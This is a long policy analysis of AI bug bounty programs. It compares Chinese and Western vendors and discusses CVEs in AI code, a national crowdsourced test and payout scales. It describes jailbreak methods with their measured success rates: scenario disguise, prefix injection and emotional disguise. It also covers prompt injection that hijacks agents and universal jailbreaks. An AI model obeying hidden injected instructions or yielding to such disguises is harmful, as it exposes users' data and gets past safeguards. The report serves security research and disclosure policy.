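| Alibaba | HackerOne for listed assets, otherwise ASRC | None on HackerOne | No mention on HackerOne | $3,250 | July 2023 |
| Ant Group | AntSRC, with payment through YesWeHack | None | No mention | $2,500, plus a bonus of up to $31,337 | May 2026 |
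| TikTok (ByteDance) | HackerOne | None | No mention | No amount in the current text | February 2026 |
| Lark (ByteDance) | HackerOne | None | No mention | $5,000 typical maximum | January 2026 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | ByteDance's Chinese center | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Baidu | Its own center | No public rule known | No public rule known | Unclear | Unclear |
| 360 | Its own center | No public rule known | No public rule known | Unclear | Unclear |
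| MindStudio (Huawei) | Project's issue tracker | MindStudio | No public rule known | None known | No date |
| MiniMax | Email, for OpenRoom | OpenRoom | No public rule known | Public credit | No date |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No public program known | None known | No public rule known | None known | None known |

Campaigns could fill some of these gaps for a few weeks at a time. Alibaba tells researchers that ASRC often holds events, and some may have covered AI. But there is little public record of any company in the table announcing a scope and multiplied rewards for its AI products and later publishing the results.

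Ant has come close with a contest. PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024) announced the event, which Ant hosted with a Chinese imaging society and the regional branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It opened on 7 September 2024 to white hats and other specialists. One track dealt with "vaccination" for models that turn text into images, and the other with detecting forged financial certificates. The work may well have improved Ant's defences, but the contest paid the best entrants for a task the organisers set, so it gave them no reason to look for flaws in Ant's own AI services.

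### Flaws in open-source AI code

Chinese companies also publish a large amount of AI software that anyone can download. White hats can test it on their own computers without an account or access to the company's servers. The company also has less control over the publication of flaws, because outside organisations will assign a flaw in public code a CVE number, which identifies it in the international catalogue of known flaws, and publish a description.

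A flaw in the code that accompanies HunyuanDiT, Tencent's image-generating model, was reported this way. The Zero Day Initiative, a program at the security firm Trend Micro that gathers flaws and reports them to the makers, told Tencent about it on 22 May 2025. It published the details 193 days later in *Tencent HunyuanDiT model_resume Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Deserialization means turning a saved file back into objects that a program can use. If the code doesn't check the file first, commands hidden in it may run as well. An attacker who got someone to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page could run commands with full control of the machine. The flaw's severity score was 7.8 out of 10.

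On the same day, 1 December 2025, the initiative published a second flaw in HunyuanDiT and similar ones in Tencent's Hunyuan3D-1, HunyuanVideo, MedicalNet and MimicMotion. The same kind of mistake in five projects suggests that Tencent's researchers shared a habit of loading files without checking them, which is common in machine-learning code. Tencent fixed the HunyuanDiT flaws in a public code change on GitHub. The advisories give no date for the fix, so it may have been available for much of the six months before publication.

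Peter Girnus, who works for the initiative, received the credit. It is uncertain whether he could have reported the flaw to Tencent's own center for a reward, but the route he used let him publish under his own name once the fix was ready.

A flaw in ByteDance's coze-studio, an open-source tool for building AI agents, became public much faster. Eric-b submitted it to the vulnerability database VulDB on 6 April 2026, in *coze-dev coze-studio &lt;= 0.5.1 SQL Injection* (2026). VulDB accepted the report on 25 April, and the CVE entry came out the next day. The flaw was in the tool agents use to query databases, and it let users reach off-limits data through chat messages. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7023* (2026), ByteDance did not respond when someone contacted it early, and a working attack was already public.

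ByteDance's side of that exchange isn't public, and the entry doesn't give the address the message was sent to, so it's unclear whether the company ignored the warning or the message went to the wrong mailbox. Either way, the flaw was published at most 20 days after it was submitted, and coze-studio users may not have had a fix. Two other ByteDance AI projects, verl and DeerFlow, received CVE entries in the same month.

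Some projects try to avoid this by telling people where to report flaws. SecretFlow, an open-source project for computing on private data that began at Ant, directs them to Ant's response center. It also accepts emails from people who don't want to open an account, and asks them to follow up if they hear nothing within 48 hours. This takes almost no effort, and it means the office that handles flaws in Ant's products also handles those in the open-source code.

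A flaw that attackers can reach through prompt injection can still get an ordinary CVE entry, as happened with Moonshot's Kimi Code, a coding assistant that runs on the user's computer. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17534* covers a faulty check in versions before 0.27.0 that was supposed to stop the assistant from fetching pages on internal networks. By default, the assistant did not ask the user before fetching. The entry gives prompt injection as an example of how an attacker gets in, but the flaw itself is the faulty check, which Moonshot could repair.

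The catalogue also includes hosted products. Debian's *CVE-2026-39107* concerns the website of Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, where a "Preview" tab displayed code written by the model without sanitizing it. A malicious script in that code would run in the user's browser. Vulners' *Moonshot AI Kimi AI 安全漏洞* (2026) shows that China's national vulnerability database, CNNVD, listed the same flaw on 3 June 2026. In one of Alibaba's listed products, the flaw would have earned no more than $150, because Alibaba caps most attacks of this type at medium severity.

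### Flaws in released weights

The HunyuanDiT flaw was in the code that loads the model. A flaw in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers, is harder to fix. Moonshot can fix a faulty check by changing a few lines of code and asking users to update. If a jailbreak works on a model whose weights are public, the developer can train and release a better version, but it cannot change or recall the copies people already have.

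Old copies of code also stay in use after a fix, so the difference is partly in users' motives. People who run vulnerable code usually have a reason to update because the flaw could harm them, while people who jailbreak their own copy of a model want the flaw and will keep the old version.

*Security Stress Test*, published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that an existing bypass worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro without any changes. One fixed piece of text could be reused across many harmful requests, so even people with little skill could use it. DeepSeek can put a filter in front of the model on its own chatbot, but that filter doesn't protect copies running elsewhere.

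This weakens the case for paying for jailbreaks of open models, since a report can improve only the next version or the company's hosted service. The DeepSeek bypass was public before V4-Pro came out, so a shortage of reports doesn't explain why it still worked. A bounty would be most useful between the end of training and the release of the weights, while the developer can still change them.

Z.ai created such an interval in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai is not known to have offered outsiders a reward for breaking those safeguards during the delay, though it may have invited some testers privately. Two weeks would have been little time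 for a bounty, because the company would have had to receive reports, reproduce attacks that work only some of the time, retrain the model and test it again.

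## Crowdsourced testing and the 2025 national test of AI products

Crowdsourced testing would have suited Z.ai's two-week delay better than a bounty, because the company that commissions the test chooses the dates and all the white hats attack the product during the same period. White hats had already tested Chinese AI products this way in a national test. In September 2025, its organisers announced that the white hats had found 281 flaws in 15 live products from 10 companies. The organisers classed 177 of these (63%) as specific to large models.

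### How a test differs from a bounty

A company that commissions a crowdsourced test is buying a service. Under the *Researcher/Bounty Hunter Terms and Conditions* of the Hong Kong platform Cyberbay, a corporate client orders a security program and researchers do the testing. The client can give the researchers things outsiders wouldn't have, such as spare accounts or an unreleased version, so a developer could have a model attacked before releasing its weights.

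The client also knows more about who is testing. Anyone can open an account with Tencent's center and file a report, but a platform that collects flaws in other companies' products must register with the state and, under the industry ministry's *网络产品安全漏洞收集平台备案管理办法* (2022), submit its rules for checking users' identities and sorting users into grades. A client with a sensitive product can presumably request only testers with higher grades.

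White hats value their standing on these platforms. BitsLab's *web3 securing plan*, a blockchain security company's marketing page, lists one team member's credentials as a place in Butian's hall of fame, first place overall on the crowdsourcing platform of the national vulnerability database CNVD, and "core white hat" status at Xianzhi, Alibaba Cloud's platform. Although this is advertising, it suggests that a good record on one platform helps a white hat find work elsewhere.

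Clients that pay for private testing usually expect to own the reports and decide who sees them. People who test models give up more under these terms than people who test websites, because a jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, perhaps with small changes, while a flaw in a website's code normally exists only there. A contract written for website testing may not specify whether a tester can later try the same wording on a rival's product if the client owns the report.

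A client can also set a budget for a test and divide it among the valid reports, so it knows the maximum cost in advance. This answers the objection that paying for jailbreaks has no natural limit.

The disadvantage for testers is that they all start at the same time. If fifty people try the best-known jailbreaks on the first morning and the client pays only for the first report of each, most of them will earn nothing. Testers therefore have a reason to report flaws before working out how serious they are, and to avoid the obvious places. A client can reduce the problem by assigning testers to different parts of the product or by paying something for duplicates.

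### What the platforms accept

Platforms also host more than short tests. On 1 December 2020, a trial bounty for openEuler, an open-source operating system that Huawei started, began on Vulbox, as gwei3 (2020) announced in *openEuler Bug Bounty Program Goes on Trial*. It covered one version of the system on two types of processor. White hats sent their reports by encrypted email to openEuler's own security team, so Vulbox seems to have done more to publicize the program than to handle reports.

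Tophant, the company behind Vulbox, also promotes response centers to companies that don't have one. 姚's slide deck *企业SRC建设与运营实践* ("Building and running a company response center") lists the advantages as flexible testing, quick results and low cost, and adds that the client can build its own security team gradually while concentrating on its main business. The slides are a sales pitch, but they describe a real option for a model developer with few security staff. The developer could have a platform receive and check reports, and add a short test before each major release.

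The rules for each test depend on what the client wants. Vulbox names one project *第1432期 某厂商Web及APP安全测试* ("No. 1432, web and app security test for a certain vendor"), which keeps the client anonymous. If Vulbox numbers its projects in sequence, it has listed well over a thousand.

The rules on Vulbox's project pages are for ordinary software. Vulbox lists three kinds of report that earn nothing under any of the three severity levels:

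- Bugs with no security consequence, such as a function that doesn't work or a garbled page.
- Flaws that nobody can exploit, including "meaningless" leaks of information and leaks of internal network addresses.
- Reports that don't directly demonstrate a flaw, such as guesses.

Applied to a chatbot, the first rule would exclude false answers and probably most banned text. The second could exclude a leaked system prompt, unless the prompt contained something useful, such as a password. The third would disadvantage attacks that work only some of the time, because a reviewer might take them for guesses.

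Another list on the site excludes weak captchas, login pages that allow unlimited password attempts, and missing security headers. Clients often exclude such items because scanning software finds many of them and few matter. But a client that reused the list for an AI product might discourage reports about missing limits in general, and such gaps can be expensive when every request costs money. It is unclear whether Vulbox or Butian gives testers a different list for AI products.

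### What the national test found

The national test covered live products, so white hats attacked the accounts, servers and filters around the models as well as the models themselves. A company's model can score well on a laboratory test while its website shows one user's chats to another. The organisers reported five main findings: improper output, information leakage, prompt injection, weak limits on resource consumption, and ordinary security flaws that persist.

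In China, *improper output* may suggest banned text, such as the abuse that Yuanbao produced at New Year. But it could also mean that a program passes a model's output to another system without checking it. That is how the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a widely used list of risks from the software security group OWASP, defines "improper output handling", and the wording of several findings resembles that list. The flaw in the "Preview" tab of Moonshot's Kimi is an example of this second meaning. A company with a bug bounty would normally pay for a report of such a flaw, as it would for any other way of running a script in someone's browser.

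*Information leakage* is the disclosure of anything the service should have kept private, such as other people's conversations or the operator's instructions. Company rules are much clearer about leaks through a web flaw than about leaks in a model's answers.

Prompt injection was the most common type of flaw in the test. If the four findings about models cover all 177 model-specific flaws, at least 45 were prompt injections, because the largest of four groups must hold at least a quarter of the total. How many would earn a reward depends on what the organisers counted. OWASP treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. If the organisers did too, the category includes many reports that Tencent would refuse. If they counted only hidden instructions that hijack an assistant, most company programs would grade the reports by the damage done, and some would earn large rewards.

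*Weak limits on consumption* let a user make the service do far more computing than it should. If a normal answer is 500 words long and a cleverly written request produces 50,000, that request uses roughly as much computing as a hundred ordinary ones, and a script can send thousands of them. White hats working under a standing bounty can hardly test for this, because a successful attack may slow the service for other users and so break the bounty's rules. In a commissioned test, the company can agree on the time and load with the testers beforehand, which may be why the national test found these problems.

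*Ordinary flaws* made up the remaining 104, or about seven per product. This finding reflects worst on the companies' existing arrangements, since response centers exist to catch such flaws and all the published reward rules cover them. Some of the 104 may have been trivial, like the missing headers that Vulbox excludes, and the companies may have known about others and not yet fixed them. But new AI products probably reached the public with flaws that a normal security review would have caught.

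This is roughly how the companies' standing programs would treat the same findings:

| Finding | Tencent's Chinese rules | Alibaba, Ant, TikTok and Lark on foreign platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Improper output | Banned text excluded, scripts or commands that run accepted | No rule for banned text, which they would probably refuse; scripts that run on other users accepted |
| Information leakage | Web flaws accepted, unclear if the model reveals the data in an answer | Accepted with proof of exposure; TikTok and Lark refuse some cases that depend on guessing identifiers |
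| Prompt injection | Probably graded by the worst result | Not named, probably graded by the worst result |
| Weak limits on consumption | Medium, if it counts as remote denial of service | Unclear |
| Ordinary flaws | Accepted | Accepted |

The companies would clearly pay for one of the five kinds of flaw and for parts of the others, so the national test probably produced many reports that their own reward rules would not have encouraged. The number is uncertain because the proportions within the 177 are unclear.

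### What the numbers can't show

The 63% figure depends on how the organisers counted similar jailbreaks. If the 177 model-specific flaws included an average of two versions of each weakness, only 88 or 89 would be distinct, and their share of the total would fall to about 46%. Companies with more than one product in the test may also have used the same model in each, so one weakness may have been counted more than once.

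The share also depends on what testers were looking for. White hats who know that a test is about AI will spend more time on the chat window than on the login page, especially if model flaws earn more. The 63% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of model-specific flaws among all flaws in Chinese AI products, but it does show that white hats can find many such flaws when asked to.

The organisers reported that products from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu had fewer flaws. These products may have been safer, or fewer people may have tested them. If two products had 40 flaws each, and any one tester had a 2% chance of finding any given flaw, 50 testers would be expected to find about 25 flaws in the first product (40 × (1 − 0.98^50)), and ten testers would be expected to find about seven in the second (40 × (1 − 0.98^10)). The second product would look more than three times as safe despite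 having the same number of flaws.

Nobody outside the test can correct for this without knowing how many testers and hours went into each product. The products may also have differed in size. A simple chatbot has fewer places to attack than an assistant that reads files, runs code and connects to other services.

Duplicate reports would help to estimate how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose two groups test a product separately, one reporting 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common. If all the flaws are equally easy to find, the first group probably found about two-thirds of them, since it found 10 of the second group's 15. That gives a total of about 30. The groups found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. Some flaws are much harder to find than others, so this method tends to underestimate what is left. But it would still be a better measure of a product's safety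 than a count of reports, and a platform that records duplicates already has the data.

The total also leaves out severity and the rate of repair. One flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a server matters more than a dozen that make a chatbot swear, but each adds one to the total. A company that had 30 flaws and fixed them all within a week may now be safer than one that had 10 and fixed none.

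The companies with fewer flaws are also weak evidence that response centers work. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba have all had one for years, and regular reports from outsiders plausibly made their websites and apps harder to attack. But Zhipu had fewer flaws too, and it has no known public reward program. It may have had good engineers, private testers or a small product, or it may have received less attention. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations. A center that excludes most reports about prompts and answers would have improved mainly the product's ordinary software.

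### Tests in 2026

There is little public sign of a second round. The national Cybersecurity Week, the government's annual publicity campaign, ran from 14 to 20 September 2026. 王 and 萧 (2026), in *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕*, report that the results published at the opening included those of a 2026 test of AI applied to cybersecurity. Judging by its name, that test measured how well AI helps with security work, not how well AI products withstand attack. Xinhua's round-up at the end of the week, *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026), describes exhibits of model guardrails and a platform for supervising agents, as well as a new version of a national framework for AI safety governance, but mentions no crowdsourced test. A second round may have taken place without publicity or under another name.

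It is therefore impossible to say whether the 15 products have become safer since 2025. Repeating the test with the same products and a similar number of testers would be the simplest way to find out, though most of the products will have new models and several now do more than chat.

A different kind of test came out in July 2026. 沈春蕾 (2026), in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, reports on an evaluation by a data company, Dongbi, and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. They put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models and tried several ways of disguising the questions. The success rates for the attacks were:

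| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 7.6% |
| Emotional disguise with examples | 26.5% |
| Emotional disguise | 30.7% |
| Prefix injection (usually, getting the model to begin its answer in a set way) | 43.4% |
| Scenario disguise (presenting the request as part of a harmless situation) | 51.3% |
| Scenario disguise with examples | 53.8% |

If the evaluators used all 313 questions each time, an average model answered about 24 of them when asked directly and about 168 when the question came inside a scenario with examples. Every model did worst on this last combination, and 21 of the 38 refused fewer than half of the questions. Adding examples to a scenario helped attacks little, and it made those with an emotional disguise slightly less effective, so a tester with limited time would do better to work on the scenario than on the examples.

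Every model faced the same questions, so the results compare models more fairly than a count of flaws found by a crowd. The results are also proportions, so a finding such as "21 models refused fewer than half" can be checked again next year. The total of 281 flaws can be compared with a later total only if the organisers repeat the same effort. But a fixed list of questions can't reveal flaws in the login page, the database or the tools connected to a model, and developers can train against the questions once they know them. White hats in a live test can try things that the organisers didn't think of.

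The evaluators also checked the models' answers against about 94,000 scientific documents and 34,000 encyclopaedia entries. Of those answers, 80.5% were fairly reliable, and 55.1% were both reliable and at higher risk of misuse. When somebody asks how to do something dangerous, a correct answer may do more harm than a wrong one, so a developer that improves a model's accuracy without improving its refusals can make it riskier.

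Nearly all of these results concern jailbreaks, and the high success rates support the view that a standing bounty for them would be expensive. They also show why a company might want a limited test. It could use a few new techniques that its filters don't catch, but it doesn't need many more examples of scenario disguise, so it can write the rules of a two-week test to pay only for new techniques.

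The evaluators recommend continuous attack testing and regular retests, because jailbreaks and models change too quickly for a single test to stay accurate. The 2025 test of live products has the same problem, since its results describe services as they were more than a year ago.

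## How scope and payouts compare with Western AI bug bounties

Western companies also reject most jailbreak reports. Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses" from its public bounty on HackerOne, and Tencent has an almost identical clause about prompts and response content. Chinese companies differ more clearly in how much they pay and in lacking the extra programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run alongside their ordinary bounties.

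### Surveys of vendors' policies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) surveyed 264 vendors for *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They drew the vendors from nine lists of AI products that Gartner, a research firm, keeps for corporate buyers, and counted each company once however many products it sold. They then looked for each company's policy in a directory of security contact files, on the large bounty platforms and through ordinary web searches. They found documents for 168 companies. For the other 96 (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address.

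Forty-eight companies (18%) mentioned AI. The team divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each one, for instance as an excluded flaw or a reason for excluding it. Two team members separately labelled the same 100 units and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then labelled the rest.

The policies contained 140 mentions of particular AI flaws. These are some of the counts, with the shares they imply:

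| Flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's text also gives 17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output, which don't match the counts. The counts are also small. If one more of the 11 companies that mention jailbreaks accepted them, the share would rise from 27% to 36%.

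Companies seem to accept flaws they define by the damage caused, such as access to another customer's data, and often refuse those they define by what the model wrote. Tencent's scoring standard makes the same distinction.

The survey is weak evidence about China because its percentages pool all countries and the team searched places that favour companies that publish in English. A Chinese company whose only rules are on its own center's website could have ended up among the 36%, and the team acknowledges that it may have missed some channels. The sample does include DeepSeek and Huawei, and Piao and colleagues count Huawei among the 115 vendors that haven't updated their policies to address AI.

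Thirty-three programs in the study published rewards that covered AI flaws, and 20 of them priced AI flaws like any other. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of the same severity, and four paid less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaws. The nine higher-paying companies often listed their AI products as core assets, as Tencent does with Yuanbao.

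The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared seven developers in July 2025 on whether they paid for flaws in the models themselves. It recorded "None" for xAI and for the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Google accepted some attacks on models but excluded jailbreaks, Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security issues, and OpenAI had given safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment. Only Anthropic was paying for jailbreaks. Stanford's December 2025 transparency report on Alibaba has no information on an AI bounty.

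Both surveys have aged quickly. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI as a vendor with a "back channel", a separate route for reports about its models that paid nothing. OpenAI has since started paying for some of these reports. The entries for Chinese companies could also be out of date, although no public program has appeared that would change them.

### What Western companies pay for

OpenAI has three bug bounty programs. The first, for conventional security flaws, opened in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. By then it had rewarded 209 reports, about nine a month.

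The Safety Bug Bounty followed on 25 March 2026. Through it OpenAI accepts reports of serious harm that don't meet the usual definition of a security flaw. The main category is an attacker's text that hijacks a victim's agent, for example one that browses the web, and makes it leak the victim's information or do something harmful. OpenAI also accepts:

- An OpenAI agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.
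- Model output that reveals proprietary information about how the model reasons.
- Ways around account bans and checks against automated use.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the program pays at most $7,500, for a high-severity flaw that can be consistently reproduced. The person who submits the flaw must also recommend a fix. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that the maximum for security flaws was still $100,000, more than thirteen times as much.

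OpenAI's staff can move a report between its two programs. This helps with prompt injection, which white hats can easily put in the wrong category. Tencent reviewers who classify an injection as a prompt problem have no second program to send it to.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as one that gets the model to use rude language. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a definite step to fix them.

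OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its private bounty for biological risks would become permanent, and doubled the reward to $50,000. To earn it, a tester needs a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer a whole set of test questions. Testers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Anthropic makes a similar division. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code, and it asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. In May 2026 Anthropic closed an unpaid program for security reports and directed everyone to the paid one.

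Anthropic has used invitation-only programs with HackerOne for jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. A year later, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks against an unreleased version of a filter that guards Claude against requests about such weapons.

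Google moved AI flaws from its older program for abuse into a new program in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), two of its security executives, wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. SecurityWeek put Google's total bounty payments for 2025 at a record $17.1 million, so the AI payments to date equalled about 2.5% of a single year's rewards.

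Google defines the accepted flaws by their effects. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters, or cause a lasting denial of service. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes an account or its data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as the developer tool AI Studio. An outstanding report can earn $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

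Google also excludes prompt injection, even though hidden instructions are an obvious way to change someone's account, which is one of the effects it rewards. It probably pays for the damage an injection causes but not for an injection with no further effect. Unlike Tencent, Google lists the effects that count in its AI products.

Google sends people to the feedback button in each product to report content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn say the button records the model version and the context, which the safety teams need to work out what happened and retrain the model. A written report to a bounty program may lack both.

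Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, and it changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied. They counted it among nine "active supporters", the companies that explain most fully which AI flaws they want reported, though even these companies exclude some.

0DIN, a bounty program backed by Mozilla, is the clearest exception on jailbreaks. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, it pays $500 for a method that gets an unmodified model past a refusal in one message. Extracting a system prompt or mounting an attack over several messages can earn $2,500.

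0DIN, by contrast, can use a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, because it turns each accepted report into a test, a finding for a customer or a signal for evaluating models.

| Program | Pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws | $100,000 | Public |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public |
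| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks (2025 terms) | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Invited testers |
| Google, AI | Harm to accounts, data, models or services | $20,000, or $30,000 for an outstanding report | Public |
| 0DIN | Refusal bypasses, system prompts, attacks over several messages | $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium | Public |

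### Three reports at OpenAI and Google

The three sample reports about Yuanbao show how much these differences matter to a white hat. The figures below assume an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar and that the white hat found the same flaw in ChatGPT or Gemini.

| Report | Tencent, Chinese rules | Tencent, foreign reporters | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned speech written as a play | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
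| Document with hidden instructions that run commands on a server | $1,840–2,040, or at least $6,120 with a monthly award | $5,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $20,000 under the AI rules, possibly more as a security flaw |
| Stranger's conversation, opened by changing a number | $570–770 if graded high | $600 if graded high | Up to $100,000 | Up to $15,000 |

The play earns nothing from any of the three companies. OpenAI wouldn't accept it without evidence of real harm, and Google would direct the white hat to the feedback button. 0DIN, which has no connection to Yuanbao, might pay $500 if the same trick worked on a model it covers.

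Running commands on a server is clearly a security flaw, so OpenAI would probably handle it under its security bounty. At Google, one panel checks both the abuse and the security reward tables and pays the higher amount, so the white hat doesn't lose money by describing the attack as an AI flaw. Either company would probably require the white hat to show that the commands had escaped the sandbox. One vendor in the survey by Piao and colleagues states this requirement directly, accepting attacks that could "break out of sandboxed interpreters".

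If a white hat gained access to a stranger's conversation, the report would go to OpenAI's security bounty, which handles access beyond a user's permissions. If the model itself revealed the conversation in an answer, Google's list would support the report because it covers leaks of sensitive information by any route. It is doubtful that Tencent would accept that report, because it excludes response content.

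These amounts aren't fully comparable. OpenAI's $100,000 is for exceptional findings, and a typical bug exposing a stranger's conversation would earn far less, while Tencent publishes a minimum for each grade. Converting at the market rate also exaggerates the gap for someone living in China, where 12,870 yuan buys more than $1,840 does in California.

The gap is still large for moderately severe flaws, where exceptional bonuses matter less. For example, if a hidden instruction makes a victim's assistant send the victim's contacts to an attacker, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 if the attack works at least half the time, and Google pays up to $15,000 if it affects a flagship product. For the same flaw in Yuanbao, Tencent would pay a Chinese reporter $570 to $770 if it graded the flaw as high, and $75 to $125 if it graded it as medium. The Western maximums are about 10 to 20 times the top of Tencent's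 "high" band.

At least one Chinese company, Ant Group, can pay more than Google's $30,000. It offers $2,500 for a critical flaw, plus a bonus of up to $31,337. However, Ant doesn't name any AI product in its rules, and it awards the bonus at its own discretion.

### Are the Chinese rules narrower?

Tencent's rules do not seem unusually narrow compared with Google's. Both companies reject jailbreak reports, seem to grade prompt injection by its results, and put their main chatbot in the top reward tier. Google pays more and explains its AI rules better. Some of that difference may come from experience, because Google set out its first detailed AI criteria in 2023 and has revised them since.

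Those early criteria were already restrictive. Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about and harmful answers that people could already find online. It is reasonable to ask whether an answer gives people something new, and this test may be why the jailbreak programs at OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on weapons. Instructions for making a pathogen could help someone do something they couldn't do before, whereas a chatbot's insult causes offence.

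OpenAI and Anthropic have bug bounties with a broader scope than any Chinese company is known to offer. Their jailbreak bounties account for little of the difference, because they pay selected testers for universal jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects, and most white hats will never qualify. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty matters more because it is public and explicitly covers hijacked agents.

Such a program would suit Tencent's own agents, QClaw and Marvis. Even without one, Tencent could remove most of the doubt about its exclusion of prompt problems with almost no effort, by adding a sentence to its standard that accepts prompt injection when it causes harm.

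The policies of Alibaba, Ant, TikTok and Lark don't mention AI, which is normal by international standards. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, the largest group of vendors, 44%, said nothing about AI in their policies. Comparing Chinese companies only with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic makes them look worse than they would beside the typical vendor. DeepSeek may be best compared with xAI, which also had no bounty for model flaws in July 2025.

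Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance differ from typical vendors in that hundreds of millions of people use their products and they have had security staff and reward budgets for years. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, against 17% of other vendors. Compared with other model developers, Alibaba is somewhat behind, since its HackerOne rules date from July 2023 and still omit AI.

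The best-prepared companies have also been changing their rules quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. Seven companies made changes in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Tencent's June 2025 exclusion could therefore be an early attempt at AI rules that it will later refine, as several Western companies did.

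Payout size is the most consistent difference, although it isn't specific to AI. Tencent pays the same for a critical flaw in Yuanbao as for one in WeChat, and that reward is lower than Google's or OpenAI's maximum. A company that wanted more reports about its AI products could raise rewards for those products alone, as the nine higher-paying vendors in the survey did.

### Should companies pay for jailbreaks?

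Most companies that exclude AI flaws give practical reasons. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five wanted reproducible results. Four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

When OpenAI had no paid program for model behaviour, it argued that problems with a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Companies pay bounties for information they can act on, and another successful jailbreak may add very little. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". A developer that already knows this has little reason to pay for proof.

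However, companies already pay for reports of problems that they can only reduce. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as often inherent in product features. Google doesn't want to switch those features off, so it looks for protections that make abuse harder at scale. A filter that blocks most attempts to get weapons instructions is the same kind of protection. So even if jailbreaks have no final fix, that can't justify refusing all reports of them.

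Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a model guarded by such a filter to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. This is good evidence that a filter can make universal jailbreaks hard to find. It is weaker evidence that a filter would stop a determined attacker, because the testers averaged only about 16 hours each and the filter covered a narrow set of subjects. Another company could offer a similar bounty to test its filter before releasing a model.

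Google's other reason for refusing jailbreaks is that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the banned play but not of an answer that a user wants in order to harm other people, and the bounty programs that cover biological weapons exist because of this second case. Telling the two cases apart requires judging harm, and security reviewers who are used to grading server access may not be well placed to do that.

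A company can deal with reproducibility fairly easily by setting a minimum success rate. Suppose a reviewer tries each reported attack 20 times and accepts it if it works at least ten times. An attack that succeeds 70% of the time would pass about 98% of the time, and one that succeeds 30% of the time would pass about 5% of the time. The test is unreliable only near the threshold, where an attack that works exactly half the time would still fail about 41% of the time. Using software to make more attempts would narrow that range.

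OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes some dangerous attacks. An email whose hidden text hijacks one assistant in ten would compromise about a hundred people if an attacker sent it to a thousand. The rule is therefore better suited to controlling the number of reports than to measuring risk. A company could accept a lower success rate for attacks that are easy to repeat and cause serious harm.

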